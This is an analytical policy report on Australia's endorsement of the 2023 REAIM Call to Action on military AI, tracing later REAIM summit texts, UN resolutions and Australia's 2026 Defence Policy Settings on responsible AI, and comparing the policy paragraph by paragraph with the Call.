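# Australia's endorsement of the 2023 REAIM Call to Action on military AI

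## What did Australia endorse in The Hague in February 2023?

Australia endorsed the REAIM Call to Action, a short text on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments agreed to it on 16 February 2023, at the close of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. It has 25 numbered paragraphs and is not legally binding. It covers military AI in general, including logistics, maintenance, personnel management and command decisions as well as weapons.

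The summit originated in 2021, when the Dutch parliament decided that the government should take a leading role in setting global norms for military AI, according to Boulanin in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised it, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands reported about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, civil society and universities, while other counts range from 1,800 to 2,500. Most of them spent the two days at public panels, product displays and an academic forum. On the second day representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, met behind closed doors, as Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* recounts, and the Dutch foreign minister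 announced the Call at the end. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

Endorsing a text like the Call to Action means declaring political support for it. Unlike a state that ratifies a treaty, an endorser takes on no legal obligation and can withdraw its support without legal consequence. It does risk its reputation, since other governments and its own public can compare its later actions with what it endorsed. News reports that described countries as "signing" an "agreement" were therefore misleading. The Call has no procedure for signature or ratification, and its last paragraph invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, which includes companies and universities.

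According to *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), published by the host, the Government of the Netherlands, the listed countries "underline the need" to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help. The Call itself contains rather more than this.

### The text, by the strength of its verbs

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* has 25 paragraphs. The first sixteen are mostly statements of belief, and the last nine, under the heading "Our call to action", are mostly requests to other people. Seven of the 25 paragraphs open with "We recognise", and four of the last nine open with "We invite". A government can recognise a need and then do nothing about it without demonstrably breaking its word.

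Paragraph 6 contains the Call to Action's only clear promise about how armed forces will conduct themselves. After noting that AI can shape decisions, the endorsers say "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. The few other first-person undertakings are promises to talk. In paragraph 17 the endorsers are "committed to continuing the global dialogue", and in paragraph 11 they "strive" to keep engaging with those who develop and use the systems.

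Even so, the commitment in paragraph 6 is narrower than it looks. Australia promised only to "work to ensure" accountability, which leaves the result open. Accountability means that some person must answer for a decision, whether or not a person made it. A navy that let software pick its targets and named an officer to answer for each one could plausibly claim to have kept paragraph 6.

Paragraph 12 addresses human oversight separately, with a weaker verb. The endorsers "reiterate the importance" of appropriate safeguards and human oversight, bearing in mind that people have limited time and capacity. An operator with only a few seconds to check a machine's recommendation can provide little oversight, so a state could read this qualification as a reason to design systems that leave more time. It could also read it as a reason to expect less of the operator. The word "appropriate" does not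 settle which reading is right, so each state may choose.

Paragraph 8 sets out a trade-off. A military that adopts AI too slowly may be at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it too early, "without sufficient research, testing and assurance", may cause unintended harm. Both claims are surely right. The endorsers "see the need" to exchange more lessons on reducing risk, but they set no level of testing that a system must pass before anyone fields it, so governments can cite the paragraph whether they want to move quickly or wait.

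Paragraph 10 covers data, which matters because a system that learns from examples reproduces their faults. The endorsers affirm that the collection, use, sharing and deletion of data should be consistent with international law and relevant national rules. They add that adequate mechanisms for data protection and data quality "should be established" from the early design phase onwards. This is among the more specific passages in the Call, but it doesn't identify who must establish those mechanisms.

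In paragraph 13, the endorsers state that military personnel who use AI should "sufficiently understand" how a system behaves and the possible consequences of its limitations, including bias in the underlying data. They conclude that research, education and training are necessary, in particular on how far users should rely on a system's output. In paragraph 14, they promote the exchange of good practice among states, so that each can understand the others' national policies, and affirm that companies should share theirs too.

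Paragraph 19 is a single sentence in which the endorsers "invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles" on responsible military AI. It is only an invitation, but it is the easiest paragraph to check because a country either has such a framework or does not. Australia's Department of Defence produced one three years later, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), in which it claims to implement the country's "commitments" under the Call.

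### What the text leaves out

The endorsers want military AI to be "in full accordance with international legal obligations". The most important of those obligations in wartime come from international humanitarian law, also known as the law of war. The Australian Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* reproduces the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of this law as a set of rules that limit the effects of armed conflict for humanitarian reasons. The rules protect people who are not fighting, or have stopped fighting, and restrict the weapons and methods that the fighting sides may use. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and take precautions to limit civilian harm. They must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

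The Call never names this body of law, although paragraph 2 uses its terms in a passage on reducing harm to "civilians and civilian objects". Australia had to obey these rules before February 2023 and still must, with or without AI, so neither the omission nor the pledge to respect existing obligations changed its legal duties.

Other omissions matter more. The Call does not define AI, the military domain or "responsible". It prohibits no use of AI and sets no deadline. Endorsers need not report on what they have done, and no body monitors them. If Australia had done nothing after the summit, it would be hard to name a paragraph it had broken, except perhaps the commitment to continue discussions.

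Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023) observed a few weeks after the summit that people there had disagreed about what the central term meant, so the missing definitions were not an oversight by the drafters. The Government of the Netherlands announced a Global Commission on AI that would, among other things, clarify how to define AI in the military domain. Boulanin calls this commission the key element of the Call, but none of the Call's 25 paragraphs mentions it. The commission was part of the Dutch announcement, so Australia took on no duty towards it by endorsing the text. By December 2023 the Dutch had announced neither the commission's members nor its programme of work.

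### Who joined, and how many

The firmest count of endorsers is 57, from the list that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) dated 16 February 2023. The list includes Australia and four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Britain and France. Among governments nearer to Australia, it includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia, but not New Zealand, Indonesia or any Pacific island state. The heading refers to "countries and territories", and Palestine is among the names.

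Many reports give "more than 60" instead. The number seems to come from the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra (2023), who told the closing session that more than 60 countries had already endorsed the Call to Action. Reuters used the same figure, and it spread from there to other reports, such as the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Nobody has published an explanation of the difference. Most likely, Hoekstra gave a provisional count and a few governments dropped out before the list was final.

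"Over 50" may be a cautious rounding of 57. It may also come from press coverage before the summit, such as iTnews' *Dutch host first summit on 'responsible' use of AI in the military*, which put expected attendance at 50 countries. The figure of 80 is the number of states at the closed meeting, so more than twenty governments attended but did not endorse the call, including India, Brazil and South Africa. Israel also took part without endorsing, which Ynetnews attributed to a fear that such a commitment would leave it at a disadvantage against its enemies.

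The procedure for joining makes the list weaker evidence of considered support. According to Boulanin, who was at the summit, states appeared as endorsers unless they had actively opted out. Some state representatives also complained that a small and mainly Western group had drafted the text, and that the final version reached them so late that some could not study it properly. If so, a state may be on the list because it made a considered decision to endorse the text, or because an official saw no reason to object.

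### How Australia's endorsement is documented

Public sources do not show which it was for Australia. No ministerial announcement from February 2023 has been found. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Week in Australian Foreign Affairs* (2023), a digest of what ministers did that week, covers a visit by Vanuatu's prime minister, earthquake relief for Türkiye and Syria, and a review of defence strategy, but does not mention The Hague. Twelve days after the summit, Australia addressed the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, which would have been a natural place to mention the summit. The statement, in the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Conference on Disarmament* (2023), discusses nuclear weapons at length and space security more briefly, but does not mention AI.

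It is also unclear who spoke for Australia in The Hague. Just Security lists Australia among the states that took part in the closed meeting but does not name a representative. Jeff Robinson, the acting Ambassador for Arms Control and Counter Proliferation, was an obvious candidate, but he was probably in Canberra, since the Australian Senate (2023) listed him among the officials at a committee hearing there on 16 February.

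The silence contrasts with Australia's announcement in November 2023 that it had joined the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, a separate text that the United States had first presented at the same summit. That announcement carried the names of the defence, foreign and industry ministers (Australian Department of Defence, *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military*, 2023).

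Still, Australia clearly endorsed the Call. The Australian Government's *Australia’s Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report* (2025) states that Australia had "joined" it. This later statement is better evidence of political support than the list is, because a government listed by default could have chosen not to mention the Call to the UN.

### The case against the text, and for it

Critics first attacked the Call to Action's lack of enforcement. "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" asked Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, in iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. Dorsey complained that states could develop military AI however they liked, provided they could call it responsible. This seems right, because the text doesn't define "responsible" and so each endorser judges its own case.

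The other main objection was that the Call does not address weapons that select and kill people without human control. The words "weapon" and "autonomous" do not occur in it. Human rights experts, in a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post, also faulted it for ignoring the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. That criticism was a little unfair, since the preamble names "unintended escalation" as a worry, though none of the paragraphs that follow proposes anything to prevent it. Boulanin reports a more damaging criticism from several observers, who thought the content as a whole went no further than eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states had already accepted in Geneva in 2019.

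The Dutch were silent on weapons because diplomats in Geneva had already been discussing autonomous weapons for a decade, and the summit was intended to complement that work by covering everything else that armed forces do with AI. But three scholars who work in Australia, Liivoja, Sanders and Walker-Munro (2023), wrote in *Law and the future of war update on the REAIM Summit* that the summit seemed to signal a shift of attention from autonomy to military AI at large, and that the Geneva group "may be on its last legs".

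Defenders of the Call mostly concede that it is thin. Just Security describes it as "relatively unspecific" about concrete measures and cautious in its commitments, but sees value in a large group of states endorsing one position, undertaking to keep the subject on the international agenda and encouraging one another to make national policy. Hoekstra called the conference "only the starting point of a long process". The Call was also a first shared text on military AI that the United States and China could both accept, at a time when they agreed on little else in this field. At the summit, the Chinese representative warned against seeking "absolute military advantage" through AI and urged that the work go through the UN, while the United States brought its own framework.

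That is a real achievement, but defenders and critics both base their arguments on the Call's lack of legal limits. The United States and other strong military powers were reluctant to accept limits that might help a rival, so stronger wording would very likely have driven away some of the countries that made the Call notable. The weak wording also lost support from Austria and South Africa, which want a ban on autonomous weapons and did not endorse a text that does not mention such weapons. Israel did not endorse it either, according to the Israeli press because it saw even this text as a constraint.

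## What has Australia done at REAIM and the UN since 2023?

Australia has endorsed both REAIM texts that followed the Call to Action, joined a separate US-led declaration, and sponsored the UN's first resolution on military AI.

### November 2023: the Political Declaration

The United States published a revised version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in autumn 2023, and 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November, according to InnovationAus' *Australia joins US-led push for military AI norms*. Australia joined the same week, while Defence Minister Richard Marles and Industry Minister Ed Husic were in Britain for an AI safety summit. Marles told reporters there that the military use of AI must not undermine a country's treaty obligations. In the Australian Department of Defence's announcement, published on 3 November, Foreign Minister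 Penny Wong said that Australia had "strengthened its contribution" to responsible AI. None of the three ministers mentioned REAIM or the Call to Action, which Australia had endorsed nine months earlier.

The Declaration is no more binding than the Call to Action, but it is much more specific. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, print its ten measures with a commentary. Both work for the US military and Steene helped develop the Declaration, so the commentary is close to an official reading. Under the measures, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Armed forces should give each system explicit, well-defined uses and test it rigorously within those uses for as long as it is in service. If a system keeps learning after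 deployment, they should monitor it to check that its safety features still work. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The Call to Action only warned against too little testing, while the Declaration adds that militaries should test a system against its documented uses. It also calls for training to reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it.

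The larger difference is that endorsers say they "will" implement the measures and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation". The Call to Action contains no promise to report. The promise here is weak, since each government decides what is appropriate, and Steene and Jenks explain that the measure on auditing gives access only to a state's own defence personnel. An Australian outside Defence would still depend on what Defence chose to publish. But a government that published nothing would find it hard to claim that it had kept the promise.

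Australia did not take a leading part in what followed. In March 2024 the US State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the first full meeting (law firm Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). By then 54 states had endorsed the Declaration. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

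That was also the last full meeting. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, reports that all work on the Declaration paused when the US administration changed in early 2025. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) also reports that the United States has suspended its efforts. Australia's undertakings still stand, but other endorsers have lost the one regular occasion on which they might have asked about them.

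### September 2024: the Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026), from Kenya's Ministry of Defence, lists the Netherlands, Singapore, Britain and Kenya as co-hosts. Australia attended and, with about 60 other countries, endorsed the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. China did not endorse it.

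REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) partly addresses the complaint that the Call to Action ignored weapons. It lists AI-enabled weapons, systems that support decisions in combat, and cyber operations among the uses of AI that deserve "particular policy attention". Its endorsers also acknowledge that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", which is firmer than the Call to Action's promise to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible. They acknowledge a need for human judgement and control over the use of force. They also want humans to stay involved in every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons, which required no concession from Australia because it has none.

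The verbs are little stronger than they were in The Hague. Endorsers "commit" in three of the twenty paragraphs, twice to further discussion and once to cooperation in helping states build expertise. Under another paragraph, work on responsible use should not hamper research and innovation. The whole list follows the words "we invite all stakeholders", so even the commitments are, read literally, invitations.

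Two months later, Mead, the deputy head of the Australian mission, spoke about the Blueprint in Vienna, at a meeting that South Korea hosted for the Asian partners of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. In *OSCE Asian Partners for Co-operation Group Meeting* (Mead, 2024), she said that Australia was "pleased" to have endorsed the Blueprint and was "uplifting" its existing controls to bring military AI into line with its commitments to responsible use. She added that national action alone would not be enough. She made no proposal for REAIM itself and pressed only one issue, bias. She said that facial recognition software reportedly recognises men's faces far more accurately than women's, and asked the panel what states could do about such faults.

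### 2024 and 2025: military AI reaches the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea had meanwhile taken the subject to the UN. On 24 December 2024, the General Assembly adopted their resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. In the resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

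Australia joined as a sponsor of the resolution after other countries had put it forward. The UN's record of the draft, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), lists 22 original sponsors, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Singapore and the Philippines, and 43 countries that added their names, including Australia. Adding a name shows more support than voting in favour, but it does not show who wrote the text. Wong later told the UN Security Council that Australia supported the resolution.

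The second resolution, 80/58, followed in December 2025 and set up three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States, an original sponsor of the first resolution the year before, voted against the second, as did Russia, while China voted in favour. Just Security's account of the vote does not mention Australia. Australia probably voted in favour, since it had sponsored the first resolution and Harjani describes support for both as overwhelming.

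Australia made its fullest statement on the subject between the two resolutions, in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. The UN had asked for submissions for the Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), which is dated 5 June. Australia's submission is dated 7 August 2025, so either it was late or the public version is a later one.

In the submission, the Australian Government recommended that states work through existing initiatives, and called REAIM and the Political Declaration "preeminent forums". It did not want discussions to expand in a way that would make them "inaccessible and diffuse". It preferred forums with technical and legal knowledge, and named REAIM, the Political Declaration and the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

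There is a good case for this, since few governments can send experts to every meeting on military AI, and Just Security has since warned of "process fatigue" even among larger states. But one of the two forums that Australia called preeminent had already been idle for months because the country running it had stopped work. REAIM also excludes Russia, whereas a UN process is slower but open to every member state.

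Australia also recommended that states share their national strategies and policies on military AI. It arguably did so itself seven months later, when Defence published its Policy Settings.

In its submission, Australia called for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to the governance of military AI, the same wording as in paragraph 18 of the Seoul Blueprint. Australia evidently took this phrase, one of the least demanding in the Blueprint, from that text, though it may have suggested the phrase for the Blueprint itself.

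### An Australian officer advises the Global Commission

The Global Commission on REAIM, which the Dutch had announced in The Hague, finished its work in September 2025 with the report *Responsible by Design*. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army sat on its Expert Advisory Group. He runs the Army's coordination office for robotic and autonomous systems and has a doctorate in computer science. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described him as the group's only "military-government representative" from Australia.

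That is somewhat overstated. Defence says the commission chose Hepworth for his military experience with AI and his academic work. He advised it as an expert, so Australia itself had no seat, and nothing in the report commits the government. His work does show that the Army was willing to let a serving officer help with such a project, and the Army had a practical interest in doing so. In the same article, Brigadier James Davis, who is responsible for planning the Army's future, said that the Army "must expand its use of AI" or face a marked disadvantage.

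The report's main idea is that developers should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start, rather than check for it at the end. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by Harjani and a colleague, counts five core recommendations in it. States took up two of them at the next summit: to ground military AI in law and ethics, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible. They left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. Nobody has said publicly which parts Hepworth worked on.

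### February 2026: the Pathways to Action

The third summit was in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the Pathways to Action on the closing day, but the United States and China did not. Some delegates said tension between Washington and its European allies had made governments wary of signing joint texts. An adviser on the process said some states were uncomfortable with its more concrete policies.

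Australia endorsed the Pathways, but the evidence does not settle when. It appears on an undated list of 45 states, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Of these states, 35 signed at the summit, and the total had reached 40 by RSIS's count on 26 February and 45 by Harjani's in early July. Since most signed at the summit, Australia probably did too. However, Waldersee named seven "major signatories", including Canada and Ukraine but not Australia.

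Whatever its date, this endorsement is better evidence of Australian support than the one in 2023, when the organisers in The Hague listed states that did not object. The Spanish list grew from 35 to 45 states over several months, which suggests that governments had to ask to be on it. Australia also joined without its main ally, while others were holding back. The Spanish list omits Malaysia, which had endorsed the Call to Action, and includes Austria, which had not.

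REAIM's Pathways to Action contains the most practical advice of the three summit texts. Its authors wanted "steps towards operationalization", and much of the document concerns what a defence ministry should do at home:

- Keep audit trails, meaning records of how people built, changed and used a system, and set up a way to report incidents.
- Conduct legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare that use AI.
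- Encourage the appointment of a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work across government.
- Train operators in a structured phase before they use a system in operations.
- Write testing requirements into procurement, and tie each system to the uses for which it has passed its tests.

The legal reviews add no new obligation for Australia, which must already review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Audit trails could be very useful after an accident, because investigators could trace who made each decision and which output they relied on, but outsiders would rarely see them. The focal point is the easiest item to check, since a government can name the person, but it is also one of the more weakly worded, because states need only "encourage" the appointment. All the measures are voluntary, as were those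 in Seoul.

### Geneva in June 2026, and Nairobi next

The talks set up by resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Just Security reports that most states there wanted a new UN process open to all, and that many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious form. China was supportive. Russia attended and criticised REAIM as "destructive", while the United States did not attend. Neither Just Security nor Harjani mentions an Australian intervention.

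A new working group is arguably what Australia had warned against the previous August. Australia could oppose the group as one more forum in a crowded field, or support it as a way to bring scattered talks together, which is how Just Security defends the idea. The First Committee had a chance to create such a group when it met again in October and November 2026, but Australia's position on a further resolution has not come to light. Meanwhile, the number of forums keeps growing. In October, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) was about to launch another one for military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

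Kenya will host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. UNIDIR (2026) described the series as "at an inflection point", and Harjani would like the next summit to produce working groups and guidelines on particular problems instead of a fourth text to endorse. That would make it easier to distinguish states that contribute from states that only sign. Australia has announced no role in Nairobi so far.

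### Has Australia shaped any of this?

The best argument that Australia has influenced the REAIM texts concerns legal reviews, but these would very likely have been included anyway. Australia has run yearly expert workshops on legal reviews since 2023 and contributed to a UN website where states share their methods. In the same period, legal reviews appeared in both the Blueprint and the Pathways, and Australian officials may well have argued for the wording. However, the American declaration of 2023 already gave legal reviews as an example of good practice, and for many states the duty to conduct them comes from a treaty of 1977.

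Kenya has a smaller defence budget than Australia and less military AI to govern, yet it co-hosted the Seoul summit, was an original sponsor of the first UN resolution, and twice brought African states together to discuss the subject before taking on the next summit. Australia has done nothing comparable within REAIM. It has been a dependable supporter, which has some value now that the number of endorsers has fallen from 57 to 45. Australia has not said that it wrote any part of the texts it endorsed.

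## Has Australia put the Call to Action into its own defence policy?

The Australian Department of Defence says its Policy Settings of March 2026 "implement Australia's commitments" under the Call to Action, the Blueprint for Action and the Political Declaration. The eleven-page document does not list those commitments or match them to Defence's own rules, and it mentions the three texts again only among the related documents at the end. It does not mention the Pathways to Action of February 2026. The copyright line gives the year as 2025, so Defence had probably drafted most of the policy before the summit in A Coruña.

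Defence also had its own reasons to write a policy. The Australian government's rules on how agencies use AI exempt the defence portfolio, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) confirmed in January that the revised version keeps this exemption. Defence told a parliamentary inquiry that it was drawing on Australia's civilian AI ethics framework, the policies of Britain and the United States, and the Political Declaration. The Australian Parliament's account of that evidence does not mention REAIM. "Implement" may therefore mean little more than that Defence looked at the Call and saw no conflict with the policy it was already writing.

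### How the policy works

The Policy Settings apply to AI at every stage from research and design to decommissioning. They cover office software as well as weapons, and expressly include frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. They bind the Department of Defence, the armed forces and the Australian Submarine Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, follows its own ethical framework.

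The Call to Action does not define AI, but Defence adopted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition: a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

Defence set three requirements: lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. Lawfulness means complying with Australian and international law, including international humanitarian law and human rights law, all of which already bound Defence.

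The values-based principles go further and require an identifiable official to answer for every outcome. Designers must make it possible to detect and correct unintended bias and harm that they can reasonably anticipate. Staff must consider how a system could affect people. The system must work reliably in well-defined uses, with provision for failure, and people must be able to trace how its outputs relate to its inputs. Defence will find tracing difficult with frontier models, whose workings are hard to inspect, and it did not explain how much tracing would be enough.

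Proportionate controls are measures such as testing, training, reporting and reviews after incidents, which should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. A program that schedules truck repairs should need less testing than one that guides a missile. But the policy has no risk categories, so the officials in charge of a system must judge how much control it needs.

### Who answers for an AI tool?

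Under the policy, each AI capability has an Accountable Officer for its current life-cycle stage. Suppose, for example, that Defence buys software that scans drone images and marks ships that may be hostile. During the purchase, the Accountable Officer might be the capability sponsor, one of the posts Defence gives as examples. This officer must document the software's risks, limitations and controls, and accept them. If tests show that the software works well in calm weather but often mistakes fishing boats for patrol craft in heavy seas, the officer should document that weakness.

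When the software enters service, accountability passes to another official, perhaps the capability manager. Before the handover, the sponsor must tell the manager about the risks, limitations and controls, and Defence must document the transfer. The manager can then delegate authority down the chain of command, for example to the captains who will use the software, but must document that too. The manager stays accountable after delegating. The sponsor still answers for earlier decisions, so a sponsor who left the fishing boats out of the record would remain accountable for that after the handover.

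If a warship later fired on a fishing boat, investigators could use these records to find out who had known about the weakness and what they had done about it. This clearly improves on the Call's looser promise of accountability. The policy is less clear about who would be held accountable for the shot itself. Defence's examples of Accountable Officers are people who manage equipment, not those who use it in battle. The policy makes these officers accountable for the system's use and outcomes, and every other official, including the captain, accountable for their own contribution. It does not set out how to divide the blame between them or specify any penalty.

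The policy also sets no single level of human control. The Accountable Officer must ensure that an "appropriate control model", an arrangement for how people and machines work together, applies. A person approves each action in one model, and supervises and can step in under another. Defence also lists human-machine teaming and "Machine-Machine-Teaming", in which systems work with one another.

This flexibility makes sense because a ship's defences may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while staff planning a strike may have days to check a recommendation. But the policy sets no minimum, even for decisions to kill. An officer under pressure to deliver a system could choose a loose model and still comply, if the choice suited the system's purpose and limits and the paperwork was in order.

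### The policy against the Call

Defence has not shown how its rules correspond to the Call, so the comparison below is the author's own. "Met on paper" means only that the policy contains a matching rule, and is not evidence that anyone follows it.

| Paragraph of the Call | What the Policy Settings contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6: humans stay responsible and accountable | An identifiable official answers for each capability at every stage | Met on paper |
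| 10: lawful use of data, with data protection and quality controls from early design | A general duty to obey the law, but no rules on data quality | Partly met |
| 12: safeguards and human oversight, given people's limited time and capacity | Controls and a control model for each system, but nothing on time pressure | Partly met |
| 13: users who understand a system and how far to rely on it | Training in proportion to risk, but nothing on over-reliance | Partly met |
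| 14: exchange of good practice | No provision for exchange with other states or companies | Not addressed |
| 19: a national framework | The policy itself | Met on paper |

The gap under paragraph 10 may be smaller than it looks, because Defence has a separate data strategy, which it lists as a related document. The gaps on time pressure and over-reliance are more serious, because either can make human oversight ineffective. An official who had worked through the Call paragraph by paragraph would probably have covered both.

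### Legal reviews of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges Australia to check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. It must do so when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Under the Policy Settings, staff who want to put AI in a weapon system must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether and when a review is necessary.

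The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) praised this as "a meaningful commitment few states have enacted". The commitment is meaningful but not new, since internal instructions that the Department of Defence released after a freedom-of-information request in 2020–21 already required a legal review of any new or "materially modified" weapon before it entered service.

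*Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) explains that AI makes these reviews harder. Lawyers normally review a weapon at a fixed point, assuming it will stay much the same afterwards, but suppliers may update or retrain AI while it is in service. If the supplier of the imagined ship-spotting software retrained it on new images six months after a review, it might recognise more warships but also make new kinds of mistake. Goussac and Liivoja ask when such a change makes a system new enough to need another review. The Policy Settings allow further reviews during a system's life, but they do not specify which changes would require one.

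Reviewers must also be able to foresee what a weapon will do, and they rely on tests to do so. Tests can measure a shell's accuracy and error rates, but AI can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data, and an enemy who tampered with that data could plant errors that ordinary tests would miss. The company that built the system often holds the information reviewers need and may withhold it to protect trade secrets. Goussac and Boulanin have therefore recommended that states publish clear expectations for suppliers of military AI, but the Policy Settings contain none.

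Some military AI may escape legal review because it is not obviously a weapon. The ship-spotting software hurts nobody by itself, but a captain may fire on its advice. The policy's passage on Article 36 covers only AI "in a weapon system", which may or may not include this software. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja favoured a broader approach, in which lawyers ask what a system does and whether international law regulates that function. This approach seems better for software that helps to choose targets.

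Even a thorough review applies only existing law, so it cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require. States also need not publish the results. Goussac and Liivoja argue that states can still build confidence by being open about how and when they conduct reviews and which standards they apply.

Australia has put effort into that kind of openness. Its armed forces' international law directorate convened expert meetings in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024 on the legal review of autonomous weapons. Experts from eight states, including the United States, Britain, Singapore and Switzerland, attended the second meeting, according to a summary of its report that the law blog barnoldlaw reproduced in *Weapons* (2024). Government experts spent the first day describing how their countries conduct reviews. Participants then discussed problems such as the role of industry and the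 security of the weapons. The report concluded that the practice of legal review "remains far from universal".

Australia submitted a paper on these meetings to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that Australia convened a third meeting in Geneva in March 2025, where participants also discussed the work of the Red Cross, civil society and universities on legal reviews.

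These workshops do more to fulfil paragraph 14 of the Call, on exchanging good practice, than anything in the Policy Settings. The Call probably did not lead to them, however. The first took place a month after the summit in The Hague, so Australia had very likely begun planning it before the summit. Its subject was also autonomous weapons, which the Call does not mention.

### Thin rules and large budgets

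The main criticism of the policy is that it lacks detail. The Conversation wrote that it "reads more like a statement of intent" and found little on how the Army, Navy and Air Force would carry it out. Defence relies heavily on testing but does not explain how it will test AI that may behave unpredictably in battle. The policy also gives little detail on monitoring, resources and reporting.

Other countries have done more. Britain issued a directive on dependable military AI in 2024, appointed officers for responsible AI across its defence ministry, and published a progress report in 2025. The United States followed its 2020 ethical principles with a detailed implementation plan in 2022. But The Conversation also notes that the US administration turned towards speed and lethality in January 2026, so a detailed plan does not guarantee that a government will follow it.

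A second criticism is that Australia is buying AI faster than it is making rules for it. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that AI now runs through almost every part of a A$425 billion investment plan, while governance has not grown to match. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026) confirms the main figures for the decade to 2035–36:

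- A$14–19 billion for command and control
- A$27–38 billion for space and cyber
- A$94–130 billion for undersea warfare
- A$12–15 billion for autonomous and uncrewed systems

The Strategist calls the money for uncrewed systems a "dedicated line", but the government has already counted it within the other lines, so adding it to them would count it twice. These figures also don't measure spending on AI. The largest includes nuclear-powered submarines, and the program's summary has no figure for AI itself.

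The amount spent on AI is unclear. Spending on uncrewed systems is probably the nearest substitute, although many of these systems need little AI. They account for about 3 per cent of the total, and Open Forum's *Send in the drones* reports that their funding has grown by A$2–5 billion since 2024. Expanding their use is also among the priorities in the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program* (2026).

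The article in The Strategist does not mention the Policy Settings, which Defence had published three months earlier, so its claim that governance lags is incomplete. Its three proposals are still useful because the Policy Settings cover them poorly or not at all: set points at which an AI-assisted decision must slow down for human review, make important outputs auditable, and state which decisions Australia will not let AI make.

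These proposals respond to the worry that in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, fast alerts could push leaders into decisions before they understood what was happening. Turillazzi's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, on which the article draws, proposes a "slow mode" that would demand stronger evidence and make the system show its uncertainty. Defence would also record the model version and assumptions behind important outputs. Defence's policy requires traceability in general terms, but it has no slow mode and no list of decisions reserved for people.

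Some critics fear instead that the policy will hold the armed forces back. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) is about electromagnetic warfare (EW), which includes detecting and jamming the radio links that control drones. It opens with a 2025 exercise in Estonia in which about ten drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. AI-enabled equipment might have found and disrupted the drones' radio links.

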